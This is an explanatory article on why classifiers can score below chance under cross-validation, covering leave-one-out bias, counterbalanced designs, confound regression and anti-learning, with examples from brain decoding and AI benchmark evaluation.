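# Below-Chance Scores as a Sign of Non-Independent Train-Test Splits in AI Benchmarks

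## Cross-validation, chance level and the need for independent splits

A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories, and researchers test it on items it did not see in training. They usually compare its score with the chance level, which is the expected score of a predictor that uses no information about the item. For two equally frequent classes, the chance level is 50%. Occasionally a classifier scores below the chance level by more than sampling noise explains, and this result is called a below-chance score.

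A below-chance score looks paradoxical. Suppose a two-class classifier gets 30% of 1,000 test items right. Reversing every answer would raise its score to 70%, so the answers must carry some information about the labels. Yet the classifier was trained to give right answers and mostly gives wrong ones. Brain-imaging researchers have traced some of these scores to the way they divided their data, because the training set contained information about the particular test items that it should not have. People who evaluate AI systems also divide datasets and fit classifiers. Is a below-chance score on an AI benchmark a reliable sign that the training and test sets were not independent?

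### Eight film reviews

If a classifier has to tell four favourable film reviews from four unfavourable ones, training and testing it on the same eight would prove little. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, part of the guide to a Python library for machine learning, points out that a model that just repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly but fail on anything new. Setting two reviews aside for testing avoids this problem, but a test with only two items is very noisy.

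Cross-validation gets around the shortage by using every review for both training and testing. The evaluator divides the reviews into parts called folds, say four folds of two, then trains a model on three folds and tests it on the fourth. The evaluator repeats this with a new model each time until every fold has been the test set once. The cross-validated score is the average over the folds. Because it comes from four models trained on different sets, it describes the training procedure more than any one classifier.

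Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with one review in each fold and eight models that each train on the other seven. It uses almost all the data for training, which helps when data are scarce, although scikit-learn's documentation recommends five or ten folds as a general rule. Stratification keeps the class proportions the same in every fold. With folds of two, each fold holds one favourable and one unfavourable review, leaving three of each for training. Leave-one-out can't be stratified, because a single review belongs to only one class.

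Most classifiers output a number before they output a category. Suppose a classifier gives four favourable reviews scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, gives four unfavourable ones 0.55, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1, and labels anything above 0.5 "favourable". It gets six of the eight right, an accuracy of 75%. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive item ranks above a random negative one. The favourable review has the higher score in fourteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Chance level for AUROC is 0.5 whatever the class balance, but the accuracy a classifier can reach without using the text depends on that balance. If seven of the eight reviews were favourable, always answering "favourable" would give an accuracy of 87.5%.

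AUROC cannot be calculated within a leave-one-out fold, because a single item provides no pair to compare. The evaluator therefore has to pool the outputs of eight models and rank them together as if one model had produced them. The scikit-learn documentation warns that predictions pooled in this way are not an appropriate measure of generalisation error.

The fewer items a test has, the further below 50% a score can plausibly fall by chance. A fair coin gives three heads or fewer in ten tosses about 17% of the time, but thirty or fewer in a hundred only about four times in 100,000. Cross-validated scores vary more than coin tosses. For 100 items, Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, put the error at roughly seven percentage points either way under the coin-toss model and about ten for cross-validation. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*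 cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% on small two-class datasets whose labels carried no information. According to *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (2016), small samples with weak effects give a lopsided distribution that can extend well below chance. A single score of 42% on 100 items therefore needs little explanation.

### Brain decoding and its odd results

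Much of the discussion of below-chance scores comes from brain decoding, in which researchers try to predict from a brain scan what a person was seeing or doing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of tissue, or voxels. In *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, the voxel signals are the features, the experimental conditions are the classes, and one trial may serve as an example. Datasets are small, and Varoquaux found a median of 89 samples across 642 imaging studies. The signal is usually weak as well. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* notes that accuracies close to chance are common and not necessarily a problem, because the aim is typically to show that information is present, not to classify well. Because researchers interpret accuracies slightly above chance, such as 55% when chance is 50%, they also notice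 accuracies slightly below it, such as 45%.

Scanning is divided into separate stretches of recording called runs. Trials from the same run resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the experiment, so the common practice is to hold out a whole run at a time. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Same Analysis Approach* that data are approximately independent between runs but not within them. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) also recommends cross-validating on full blocks of correlated data.

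Even when whole runs were held out, scores sometimes fell below 50%. In *below-chance classification performance*, a message to the mailing list of a brain-decoding toolbox, Rissman (2008) described a neural network that kept scoring 43–45% on balanced data. Rissman also described a colleague's analysis that scored about 25% after the colleague deliberately kept only the least informative voxels. Francisco Pereira, another list member, had seen below-chance scores when the examples in one fold differed markedly from those in the others. Yaroslav Halchenko, also on the list, had seen them when the test items of the two classes came from opposite ends of the recording. Halchenko advised shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis many times to estimate the distribution of chance scores on that dataset, called the permutation null.

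A year later, *revisiting the issue of below-chance classification performance* (Rissman, 2009) reported the same problem, with detailed results for one participant. The data consisted of 114 trials, 57 from each class, spread over ten runs, with 23,000 voxels per trial. A logistic regression classifier got 36% right, with an AUROC of 0.37, compared with a mean of 0.60 across sixteen participants. Accuracy was below 50% in nine of the ten runs and exactly 50% in the other. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, got 38.6% right with the same AUROC. When Rissman shuffled the labels, performance was at chance.

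A fair coin would do this badly over 114 tosses about once in 500 attempts. But Rissman had by then run thousands of analyses on dozens of people, so some results this rare were bound to turn up. The second classifier used the same trials, so its agreement adds little evidence. Rissman also found that accuracy dropped further, to 27.5%, on the quarter of trials where the classifier was most confident. That is about eight right answers out of 28 or 29, only two fewer than the overall rate would have given. Luck could explain this one participant's result, but it is a less convincing explanation for the general pattern, since several laboratories had told Rissman of similar results.

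Halchenko found that neighbouring trials in the list of labels belonged to different classes 68 times and to the same class only 45 times. He suggested, while calling the idea wild guessing, that the classifier might have learned some rhythm in the recording that matched this alternation in the training data but not in the held-out run. Shuffling the labels would destroy the alternation, so the shuffled analyses could look normal even though the real one did not. Others pointed to "anti-learning", in which a classifier's decisions are systematically reversed between training data and independent test data. In 2013 Rissman wrote that the cases still made no sense to him.

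The thread revived that year because another researcher, Hunar Ahmad, found that three of 29 participants scored 30–40% while most of the others scored above 60%. Ahmad trained the classifier on scans made while people memorised material and tested it on scans made while they recalled it. A list member, Jing Wang, reanalysed one participant's data and got 28% with the same split. After mixing the two sessions and splitting them at random, Wang got 78%. Ahmad objected that mixing the sessions defeated the purpose of the study, and reported that cross-validation within either session alone also gave results well above chance. The pattern that separated the classes in one session seems to have been reversed in the other. Such a reversal is a difference between training and test data, and nothing in Ahmad's account suggests that information leaked from one to the other.

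### What can and cannot lie below chance

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2016), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argued that a person's true decoding accuracy can never be below chance, even though measured accuracy can be, because decoding accuracy measures information. A classifier can tell faces from houses whether a brain region responds more strongly to faces or to houses. True accuracy therefore depends on the size of the difference, regardless of its sign, and is lowest, at 50%, when the region carries no information.

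The best possible classifier for a two-class task cannot be right less than half the time. If it were right 30% of the time, a classifier that always gave the opposite answer would be right 70% of the time, so the first could not be the best.

Estimated accuracy can fall below chance even when true accuracy does not. In a simulation by Allefeld and colleagues, one participant has a true accuracy of 51.5%, but cross-validation on limited data often estimates it at under 50%. They also address the objection that researchers often see below-chance accuracies, and attribute some of these to noise. When the evidence is too strong for noise to explain, they think the most likely reason is that the parts of the dataset do not come from the same distribution, in which case cross-validated accuracy is no longer a meaningful measure of information. They make an exception for studies that train on one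 pair of conditions and test on another, where a true accuracy below chance may be possible.

Allefeld and colleagues define true accuracy as the average of the estimates over infinitely many repetitions of the experiment with the same person. Averaging removes noise but not bias, and some cross-validation procedures are biased downwards even on random data. The claim that true accuracy cannot fall below chance therefore holds for an optimal classifier tested on independent items, but not for every average that cross-validation can produce.

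Even when training and test items are independent, a particular classifier can have below-chance accuracy because of an unlucky training sample. For example, suppose two classes of measurements are each bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, and their true averages are only 0.2 apart. With ten training items per class, the sample averages fall in the wrong order about one time in three. A classifier that then assigns each new item to the class with the nearer sample average has learned the rule backwards. Its accuracy on new data will be below 50%, however many test items are collected. It can be as low as 46%, while a classifier that learned the right order can reach at most 54%. Averaged over many training samples, accuracy is still slightly above 50%, so in this example independent sampling can produce individual classifiers that do worse than chance, but not a systematic reversal.

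### Two ways for a split to be non-independent

A classifier is supposed to learn about the population its items come from. For example, if favourable reviews tend to contain the word "superb", the training set should show this. A split is non-independent when the training set carries information about the particular test items, or their labels, that knowledge of the population alone would not provide.

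Fixed-total dependence arises because class counts or means are fixed over the whole dataset, so removing test items shifts the training set in the opposite direction from those items. If four of eight reviews are favourable, holding out a favourable one leaves three favourable reviews among the seven used for training, while holding out an unfavourable one leaves four.

The shift is small, but it fully reveals the test label. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) found in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that it can push ordinary classifiers below an AUROC of 0.5 on random data.

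Shared-content dependence arises when related items, such as duplicates, pairs or items from one source, fall on both sides of the split. In scikit-learn's example, a medical dataset has several samples from each patient, and a flexible model can learn the features of the patient instead of those of the disease.

Both are forms of leakage, in which information about test items or their labels reaches training, preprocessing or the prompt. Rescaling all features with averages computed over the full dataset also leaks a little information about the test items. Contamination is leakage in which a language model's training data includes the benchmark items.

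Leakage often inflates scores, but Görgen and colleagues constructed a balanced experiment in which the conditions have no effect and cross-validation returns an accuracy of 0%. To detect such problems, they proposed what may be called a same-analysis test, which runs the unchanged pipeline on design variables (such as trial order), control data or random data to see what score it gives.

### Benchmark harnesses

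A benchmark harness is the software that loads a benchmark, builds the prompts or fits the classifiers, and scores the outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the similar term "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs tests end to end, and describes the simplest kind of test as a prompt, a response and some grading logic. A test of this kind has no folds and fits nothing to the benchmark data. Testing one question does not change the model before the next, so fixed-total dependence cannot arise. Contamination can still affect the score, since the model's earlier training may have included the questions.

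The chance level also depends on the answer format. With two answer options, reversing the answers of a model that scores 10% would give a score of 90%. With four options, the chance level is 25%, and someone who ruled out that model's choice and guessed among the other three would be right only 30% of the time. On tasks with open-ended answers, such as repairing software, guessing almost never succeeds, so the chance level is practically zero and no score can fall below it.

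Other harness runs involve something like a training set. Few-shot examples are solved items that the harness places in the prompt before the test item. If they come from the same pool as the test items, choosing items for one set changes which items are left for the other. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, for instance to test whether they distinguish true statements from false ones. Each item has thousands of activation values, and there are sometimes only a few hundred labelled items, so training a probe is much the same statistical problem as decoding a brain scan, and researchers often evaluate it with the same cross-validation.

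## Why removing test items can push scores below chance

Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, gave an example of a classifier that scores 0% under cross-validation. The classifier, a majority rule, ignores the items' features and always predicts the more common class in the training set. On a balanced two-class dataset, it should be right half the time.

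Suppose there are ten items, five positive and five negative, and the evaluator uses leave-one-out. Holding out a positive item leaves four positives and five negatives, so the rule predicts "negative" and is wrong. Holding out a negative item reverses the counts, so the rule predicts "positive" and is wrong again. It gets all ten items wrong. The same would happen with 1,000 balanced items, because removing one item always puts the other class in the majority.

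Kohavi also applied the rule to a dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. Guessing would score 33.3%, but the rule scores 0% under leave-one-out. Since every fold has the same score, the standard deviation across folds is also zero, which makes the estimate falsely appear very reliable.

As with the eight film reviews, the training labels reveal the held-out item's label, but the majority rule predicts the wrong label.

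The same thing happens with any class balance. Let n items have labels y of 0 or 1, with mean μ. When the evaluator removes item j, the mean of the remaining labels is

(nμ − y_j) / (n − 1) = μ + (μ − y_j) / (n − 1).

With ten balanced items, the training mean is 4/9 if the held-out item is positive and 5/9 if it is negative. The training mean always moves away from the held-out label, in proportion to that label's distance from μ, so the training mean and the held-out label have a correlation of exactly −1 across folds. Austin and colleagues call this "distributional bias" and note that the derivation assumes nothing about the data, the model or the type of task. The gap between the two possible training means is 1/(n − 1), which is 0.11 for ten items and 0.001 for 1,000. Any gap, however small, changes the majority rule's prediction.

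Larger test sets reduce the effect. If the evaluator holds out p items whose mean label is t, the training mean is μ + p(μ − t)/(n − p). The training and test means still have a correlation of −1, but a test set of several items usually contains both classes, so the rule gets some of them right. With ten balanced items, its expected score rises from 0% under leave-one-out to 28% with random folds of two items and 36% with random folds of five items. With 1,000 balanced items, it rises from 0% under leave-one-out to about 46% with ten random folds and 49% with two folds. When Kohavi randomly assigned two thirds of the irises to training and one third to testing, the rule averaged 21.68% over 500 splits.

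### Fixed and random class counts

The score of 0% is a bias if the dataset was guaranteed to be balanced, but only bad luck if it was balanced by chance. Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin decide the ten labels. If six items are positive, removing a positive item leaves five positives and four negatives, and removing a negative item leaves six and three. The majority rule predicts positive either way, so it is right about the six positive items and wrong about the four negative ones. The possible results are as follows.

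| Items in the larger class | Share of datasets | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 41.0% | 60% |
| 7 | 23.4% | 70% |
| 8 | 8.8% | 80% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 100% |

The average score over all datasets is exactly 50%, so leave-one-out is unbiased here. It is also very unreliable, since a quarter of the datasets score 0% and none score near 50%.

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) analyzes how unreliable cross-validation is for the majority rule. When each label is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the rule's cross-validated score averages 50% for any number of folds k, so the error comes from variance. The score's mean-squared error grows in proportion to √k/n, which becomes 1/√n for leave-one-out, where k equals n. Testing the rule on n fresh items would give a much smaller mean-squared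 error of 1/(4n). For 100 items, the paper's formulas imply a typical error of 15 percentage points with leave-one-out, 6.4 points with two folds and 5 points with 100 fresh items.

Two folds are therefore the best choice for this rule, although evaluators often use many folds to get more out of a small dataset. Nachum and colleagues also proved a result beyond the majority rule: for any method that chooses the classifier with the fewest training errors from at least two candidates, some data distribution makes the error at least this large. Their proof uses a distribution in which all items have identical features and random labels, so the method can only learn which label is more common. It doesn't show that such errors are typical of datasets with informative features.

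An evaluator who deliberately collects five items per class gets the result in the top row of the table every time. Repeating the study with new items wouldn't correct the low score, because the new dataset would also be balanced. Many benchmarks have equal class counts by design, and for them the low score is a bias.

### Feature averages

Few people would use a majority rule in practice, but removing test items also shifts the average features of each class. Suppose a dataset has n items per class, and the class averages on some feature differ by D. The evaluator holds out p items from each class, and the averages of these test items differ by d_test. The difference between the class averages in the training set is then

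(nD − p·d_test) / (n − p).

If D is zero, the training difference always has the opposite sign to the test difference. For example, a classifier would learn that positives have higher values, but in the test set they would have lower ones. If D is small and positive, the two signs match only when d_test is between 0 and nD/p.

Jo Etzel, who writes a blog about brain decoding, illustrated this with a toy dataset in a post about *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*. Each class had twelve items drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two curves' averages were 0.2 apart. Etzel divided the items into three folds, holding out four per class each time. If the class averages differ by D across all the items and by d_test in the test items, they differ by 1.5D − 0.5d_test in the training items. When D is 0.2, a test difference of 1 gives a training difference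 of −0.2, and a test difference of −1 gives 0.8. Either way, the classifier learns the wrong direction for its test items. Differences of this size are not unusual between averages of four items. In one of Etzel's folds, the test averages were in the opposite order to the training averages, and a classifier that drew its boundary midway between the training averages would have got one of the eight test items right.

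Leave-one-out can produce even lower scores. Suppose both classes have 15 items and an average of exactly 0, and the evaluator holds out a positive item with a value of 1. The other 14 positives now average −0.07, while the negatives still average 0, so the held-out item is closer to the negatives' average. Holding out a positive item with a value of −1 would leave the others averaging 0.07, so that item would also be closer to the negatives' average. A classifier that assigns each item to the nearer class average therefore gets every item wrong. The score rises quickly as the averages separate, and is above 40% when they differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

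Such datasets are a minority, so the distribution of scores is lopsided. In *Optimizing parameters and algorithms of multivariate pattern classification for hypothesis testing*, a thesis that includes the article Etzel discussed, Jamalabadi (2017) simulated 10,000 datasets of 15 items per class, with one feature and no true difference between the classes. The mean score was 50% for every number of folds. Under leave-one-out, only 30.5% of the datasets scored below chance, but some scored 0%. It takes ten scores of 55% to balance one of 0%, so the most common scores lay above chance. With two folds, 62% of the datasets scored below chance, but rarely by more than ten points.

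Jamalabadi also proved that a linear classifier's expected score is below chance whenever the two sample averages are equal, whatever the distribution of the data or the number of folds. The thesis sometimes describes this as a result about "data sets with no effect", but random data do not always score below chance. Even when two populations are identical, samples from them usually have somewhat different averages. Datasets whose averages happen to be far apart score above 50%, because the training and test items tend to share the accidental difference. These higher scores offset the below-chance scores of the other datasets.

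The same skew appeared in recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) from people looking at pictures from two categories. Jamalabadi ran a leave-one-out analysis for each of about 1,600 small regions of the scalp and moments in time. For one participant, the scores averaged 52.7% and peaked at 55%, but 27.5% of them were below 50%, with a long tail of very low scores. All 1,600 analyses used the same 60 trials, so they count as one example. An evaluator who counted the regions scoring above 50% would conclude that most carried information, but a skewed distribution could produce the same count without any information.

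Leave-one-out also makes above-chance scores easier to get, but those scores are not better evidence. In the simulations, the two class averages had to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations before a leave-one-out score was statistically significant, compared with 0.8 for two folds. In the EEG data, 13% of the analyses were significant with two folds and 9% with leave-one-out.

Etzel accepted the explanation for below-chance scores but was suspicious of the lopsided distributions. Etzel expected scores on shuffled labels to be roughly bell-shaped and wondered whether the labels had been shuffled incorrectly. That objection could apply to the EEG results, but not to the simulated ones, for which Jamalabadi drew new data each time.

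Below-chance scores also depend on the type of classifier. In Jamalabadi's simulations, linear classifiers averaged below chance when the sample averages were close together, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training item, did not. However, the linear classifiers were clearly more accurate when there was a moderate difference. Having many uncorrelated features reduces the problem, because the classes will always differ by luck on some of them. With 100 uncorrelated features, the distribution of scores was almost symmetrical, but with 100 correlated ones it was lopsided again.

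### Rankings pooled across folds

The models whose scores an evaluator pools to calculate a leave-one-out AUROC have each learned from a slightly different class balance.

Suppose a model learns nothing from the features and scores each item by the share of positives in its training set. With ten balanced items, every positive gets 4/9 and every negative gets 5/9. Every negative therefore ranks above every positive when the scores are pooled, and the AUROC is 0. Random class counts restored the majority rule's average accuracy to 50%, but they don't change the AUROC here, which is 0 for any mixture of the two classes. With six positives and four negatives, for example, the positives get 5/9 and the negatives get 6/9.

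Austin and colleagues built a dummy predictor that exploits the same leak. It scores each item with the negative of the training mean, without using the test item itself. This ranks every positive above every negative, giving an AUROC of 1.0 on any dataset. The leak can therefore produce the worst possible score or the best, depending on how the predictor uses the training labels. Ordinary classifiers tend to score low because their predictions stay close to the training mean when the features are uninformative.

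Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, had already explained the problem for studies that classify patients by gene activity. Many classifiers, in effect, add two quantities together:

log odds of being positive = log of the evidence from the features + log of the ratio of positives to negatives in training.

If a fold's training set has too many positives, the second term raises the scores of all the fold's test items by the same amount. But the fold's test set has too few positives, so the items with raised scores are disproportionately negative. The increase doesn't change the ranking within the fold and matters only when the evaluator compares scores from different folds.

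Evaluators can avoid the problem by calculating an AUROC for each fold and averaging the results, except under leave-one-out, where each fold has only one item. In simulations by Parker and colleagues with 30 items, ten folds and no signal, the averaged AUROC stayed at 0.5, while the pooled AUROC fell below 0.5 at every class balance and sometimes below 0.3. Accuracy was too low mainly when the classes were close to equal in size or weighted to count equally. Averaging doesn't correct accuracy, because the class balance of the training set can change the answers within a fold.

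In the version of their study that *Science Advances* published in November 2025, Austin and colleagues measured how much leave-one-out lowers the scores of ordinary classifiers. They generated datasets of at least 250 items with 20 random features and random labels, varying the share of positives from 10% to 90%, so the AUROC should have averaged 0.5. Under leave-one-out, it averaged 0.23 for logistic regression and 0.48 for a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest neighbours. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also averaged 0.48, but on datasets of 100 items.

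The AUROC of a balanced 250-item dataset with no signal varies by roughly 0.04 either way, so a single study could not detect a bias of 0.02, but an AUROC of 0.23 would be obvious. Logistic regression did so much worse because it usually includes regularisation, a penalty that keeps the influence of each feature small. With a strong penalty, all the predictions are close to the share of positives in the training set, and even a shift of 0.004 between folds can reorder them. The AUROC was 0 at the strongest penalty settings and 0.48 at the weakest.

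Larger folds also reduce this bias, but slowly. The bias makes the dummy predictor's score too high. When the classes were balanced, its AUROC fell from 1.0 with one item per fold to 0.76 with four. When one class made up only 10% of the data, the AUROC with four items per fold was 0.88. The AUROC still averaged 0.55 with 100 items per fold.

### How much signal it takes to hide the effect

The log-odds formula also shows why informative features protect a classifier. With ten balanced items and leave-one-out, the training labels favour the wrong class by five to four. The classifier will still be right if the features favour the correct class by more than five to four. With 100 items, the ratio is only 50 to 49, so very weak evidence from the features is enough to outweigh it. The majority rule scored 0% at any size because it uses no features.

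Austin and colleagues compared ordinary leave-one-out with a corrected version on 49 real classification datasets from a public repository. They randomly selected 50 items from the two most common classes in each dataset, to imitate the small studies in which people use leave-one-out. The median AUROC of logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with the correction. The method made little difference where the classifier was almost perfect. But on several datasets the AUROC was 0 with ordinary leave-one-out, while none was below 0.4 after the correction.

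They repeated the comparison with only two summary features per dataset, to give the classifier less information. Under ordinary leave-one-out, a quarter of the datasets had an AUROC of 0.06 or less, although the median was 0.73. After the correction, the 25th percentile was 0.54 and the median was 0.77. An extremely low AUROC can therefore occur on a real dataset even when the labels and code are correct.

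The effect on published medical models was small. Austin and colleagues reanalysed four, including one that predicts premature birth and one that predicts complications of cancer immunotherapy, and the AUROC rose by 0.005 to 0.021. All four had scored about 0.7 or more, so they had a good deal of signal. In studies like these, the bias might affect a close comparison between two models, but it wouldn't make a working model appear worse than chance.

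This bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Leave-one-out lowers the scores of strongly regularised classifiers the most, so it favours weaker regularisation. In the immunotherapy data, the best AUROC across the settings was 0.817 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.845 with the correction, and the best setting under the correction had stronger regularisation. On random data, the final scores were still below chance as long as the outer loop was leave-one-out, even when the setting was chosen by a separate five-fold cross-validation within each training set.

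### Keeping the training balance constant

The bias from class counts disappears if every training set has the same class balance. Stratification achieves this when the classes divide exactly among the folds. Austin and colleagues tested logistic regression on random datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.50 with stratified folds of two items from balanced data, and with stratified folds of five items when positives made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the data. When positives made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, five items could not reproduce the class balance, and the AUROC was below 0.45.

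Stratified folds can therefore still have the problem. Parker and colleagues give the example of 30 balanced items in ten folds. Each fold has three items, so even a stratified fold has two of one class and one of the other. The training set then has 13 items of the first class and 14 of the second. A rule that always predicts the training set's majority class would get one item in three right in every fold and score 33%.

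Leave-one-out needs a different solution. Austin and colleagues used rebalanced leave-one-out, in which, for each fold, the evaluator also drops a randomly chosen training item from the class opposite to the test item. With five positives and five negatives, holding out a positive means also dropping a negative, so every training set has four of each. The dummy predictor then has an AUROC of 0.5, and logistic regression on random data averages 0.5. For two classes, this is the procedure that Parker and colleagues had proposed as "balanced leave-one-out cross-validation".

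Austin and colleagues advise against using ordinary leave-one-out and then subtracting the training mean from each prediction. They found that this made scores too high in some cases, such as for classifiers that rely on a few nearest neighbours. Rebalancing is only approximate for tasks that predict a number instead of a class, since there may be no training item whose removal exactly offsets the test item. It reduced the bias on random data by a little under half.

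Rebalancing and exact stratification keep the class counts constant, but they don't remove the shift in feature averages. Jamalabadi found lopsided scores even for classifiers that assign each item to the nearer class average. As Parker and colleagues note, this kind of classifier ignores how common each class is, so the class counts cannot bias it. When items are drawn independently from their populations, those scores still average 50% on random data. But if the designers have matched the two classes on a feature such as length, D is zero in every dataset they build, so there are no datasets with high scores to balance the low ones.

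## Matched and counterbalanced items separated by the split

Designers match classes on features other than text length. In brain imaging, they often match the order of presentation, because people may be more alert on the first trial of a run than on the second. If condition A always came before condition B, a difference between the recordings could come from the condition or from the order. Experimenters therefore counterbalance the order, putting A first in half of the runs and B first in the other half.

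Görgen and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 0% in an experiment with this design. The experiment has four runs of two trials each, in the orders AB, AB, BA and BA. The measurement is 10 on every first trial and 20 on every second trial, regardless of condition. Condition A therefore gives 10, 10, 20 and 20, and condition B gives 20, 20, 10 and 10. Both average 15, so a t-test, which compares averages, correctly finds no difference.

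Suppose the researchers now hold out run 1 as the test fold and train a classifier on the other three runs.

| Run | Order | Value for A | Value for B | Use in this fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | 10 | 20 | Test |
| 2 | AB | 10 | 20 | Training |
| 3 | BA | 20 | 10 | Training |
| 4 | BA | 20 | 10 | Training |
| Training average | | 16.7 | 13.3 | |

The classifier learns that A has higher values than B and puts its boundary at 15. In the test run, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both trials wrong. Holding out run 2 leaves the same training values. Holding out run 3 or run 4 leaves two AB runs and one BA run, so the classifier learns that B has higher values, but A is higher in the test run. Across the four held-out runs, it gets all eight trials wrong. The score would still be 0% if B's values were really 3 units higher than A's.

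This is fixed-total dependence in trial order rather than class label. The design fixes the number of runs in each order, so removing an AB run leaves the BA runs in the majority, just as removing a positive item left Kohavi's majority rule with more negatives than positives. The class counts have no effect, because every training set has three trials of each class and every test set has one of each.

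Holding out whole runs is the usual protection against dependence between trials, but here it separates the matched runs. The same could happen with text. Suppose a benchmark takes film reviews from four websites, and its designers make favourable reviews longer on two of them and shorter on the other two, so that length is unrelated to the label overall. If a classifier that relies on length is trained on three websites and tested on the fourth, two of its three training websites will always have the opposite pattern to the test website.

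### Two remedies and a test on real scans

One remedy is to choose the order of each run at random. Four runs have 16 equally likely sequences of orders. Six of them have two runs in each order and score 0%. Eight have three runs in one order and one in the other, and these score 75% because the classifier is wrong only about the odd run. The other two use one order throughout and score 100%. The average is exactly 50%, but no single experiment scores 50%, and one in eight would appear to show perfect decoding of a difference that doesn't exist.

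The other remedy is to keep the design and hold out two runs at a time, one in each order. For the sequence AB, AB, BA, BA, the test sets could be runs 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. The pairs that Görgen and colleagues list suit the sequence AB, BA, AB, BA. In each test set, the values 10 and 20 each belong once to A and once to B, so any rule based on the value scores exactly 50%.

Görgen and colleagues also found the effect in fMRI scans of 17 people, with six runs each. A classifier could distinguish first trials from second trials, so trial order strongly affected the recordings. They then assigned the labels A and B so that A came first in three runs and B came first in the other three. Holding out one run at a time gave accuracies significantly below chance. When they trained on two runs of each order and tested on the remaining two, the scores were neither above nor below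 chance.

More data would not necessarily have helped. Scanning more people makes the bias easier to detect, because everyone has the same design. Adding runs brings the score closer to 50% when the recordings are noisy, but it also makes the estimate more precise, so a small deficit can still be statistically significant. The same design also biases measures other than classification accuracy. Görgen and colleagues point out that cross-validated distances between two patterns of activity will be negative.

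### Confounds removed before the split

When researchers can't match the classes in advance, they may try to remove the unwanted difference afterwards. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tested ways of doing this on brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. The classifier had to predict a person's gender from local brain structure. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone was enough to score about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. A high score from the full scan could therefore be due to size alone.

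The usual solution is confound regression. For each voxel, researchers fit a line that predicts its value from brain size, then subtract the prediction from the value. When Snoek and colleagues fitted the lines to all 217 people and then ran ten-fold cross-validation, scores were significantly below chance in every analysis of white matter and in some analyses of grey matter. When they fitted the lines to each training set and applied them to the corresponding test set, every score was significantly above chance.

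Regressing out a confound on the whole dataset makes the classes too similar. If the confound is identical to the label, subtracting the fitted lines makes the two classes' averages equal on every feature, and the score falls for the same reason as with matched text length. A weaker confound has a weaker effect. Random features always have some accidental correlation with the labels. If the confound and the label have a correlation of r, regression multiplies the typical size of these accidental correlations by √(1 − r²), which is 80% for r = 0.6 and 60% for r = 0.8.

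As in Jamalabadi's simulations, classifiers tend to score below chance on random datasets whose classes happen to differ very little. Snoek and colleagues generated 500 random datasets, each with 100 items and 200 features, and found a correlation of 0.73 between accuracy and the spread of the feature-label correlations. They also measured how far these correlations differed between the training and test sets, giving more weight to the features on which the classifier relied. This difference had a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy, as expected, since a classifier will usually be wrong when the features it relies on reverse direction in the test set.

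They then applied whole-dataset regression to random data, varying the number of features and the strength of the confound. Accuracy fell as either increased, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a confound perfectly correlated with the label. Regression within each fold gave chance-level scores throughout. The number of features matters because each one biases the classifier slightly in the wrong direction, and these biases add up while the noise in different features partly cancels out. In a separate simulation with only five features and a confound correlation of 0.65, whole-dataset regression seemed to work well, so a test with few features could miss the problem.

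This is leakage through preprocessing, since the fitted lines depend on the test items, but it lowers the score instead of raising it. An evaluator could make the same mistake by removing the effect of text length from a language model's activations before splitting the data. The mistake may also have hidden real effects in published work. Snoek and colleagues suggest that it could explain why Todd and colleagues (2013) could no longer decode which rule people were following after regressing out reaction times. A later study that controlled for reaction times differently did find widespread decoding, but the two studies differed in other respects, so the mistake is only a possible explanation.

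Deleting people until the classes match is not a safe alternative. Snoek and colleagues removed 40–46% of their sample to make brain size unrelated to gender, and many scores stayed the same or rose. The procedure tended to discard people who were hard to classify. In a simulated example chosen for its especially large effect, the classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded items and only 20% of those that remained.

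### Anti-learning

Some members of the brain-decoding mailing list had suggested that Rissman's results were a case of anti-learning. *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron* (Kowalczyk and Chapelle, 2005) describes anti-learning as a property of datasets, distinct from overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data. An overfitted model that has learned only noise should do no better than chance on new items, while an anti-learning model does reliably worse than chance.

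The simplest example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The points (0,1) and (1,0) are therefore true, while (0,0) and (1,1) are false. Suppose a classifier has to predict (0,0) after training on the other three points. The two closest points, (0,1) and (1,0), are both true, so a nearest-neighbour classifier wrongly predicts "true". A straight line that separates the true training points from the false one also puts (0,0) on the true side. Both methods get the held-out point wrong whichever point is left out.

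In *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013), Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues wrote that any machine-learning method trained on three of the points will get the fourth wrong. This claim is too strong, because a classifier that copied the label of the farthest point would always be right. The result depends on the assumption, shared by most classifiers, that similar items tend to have the same label.

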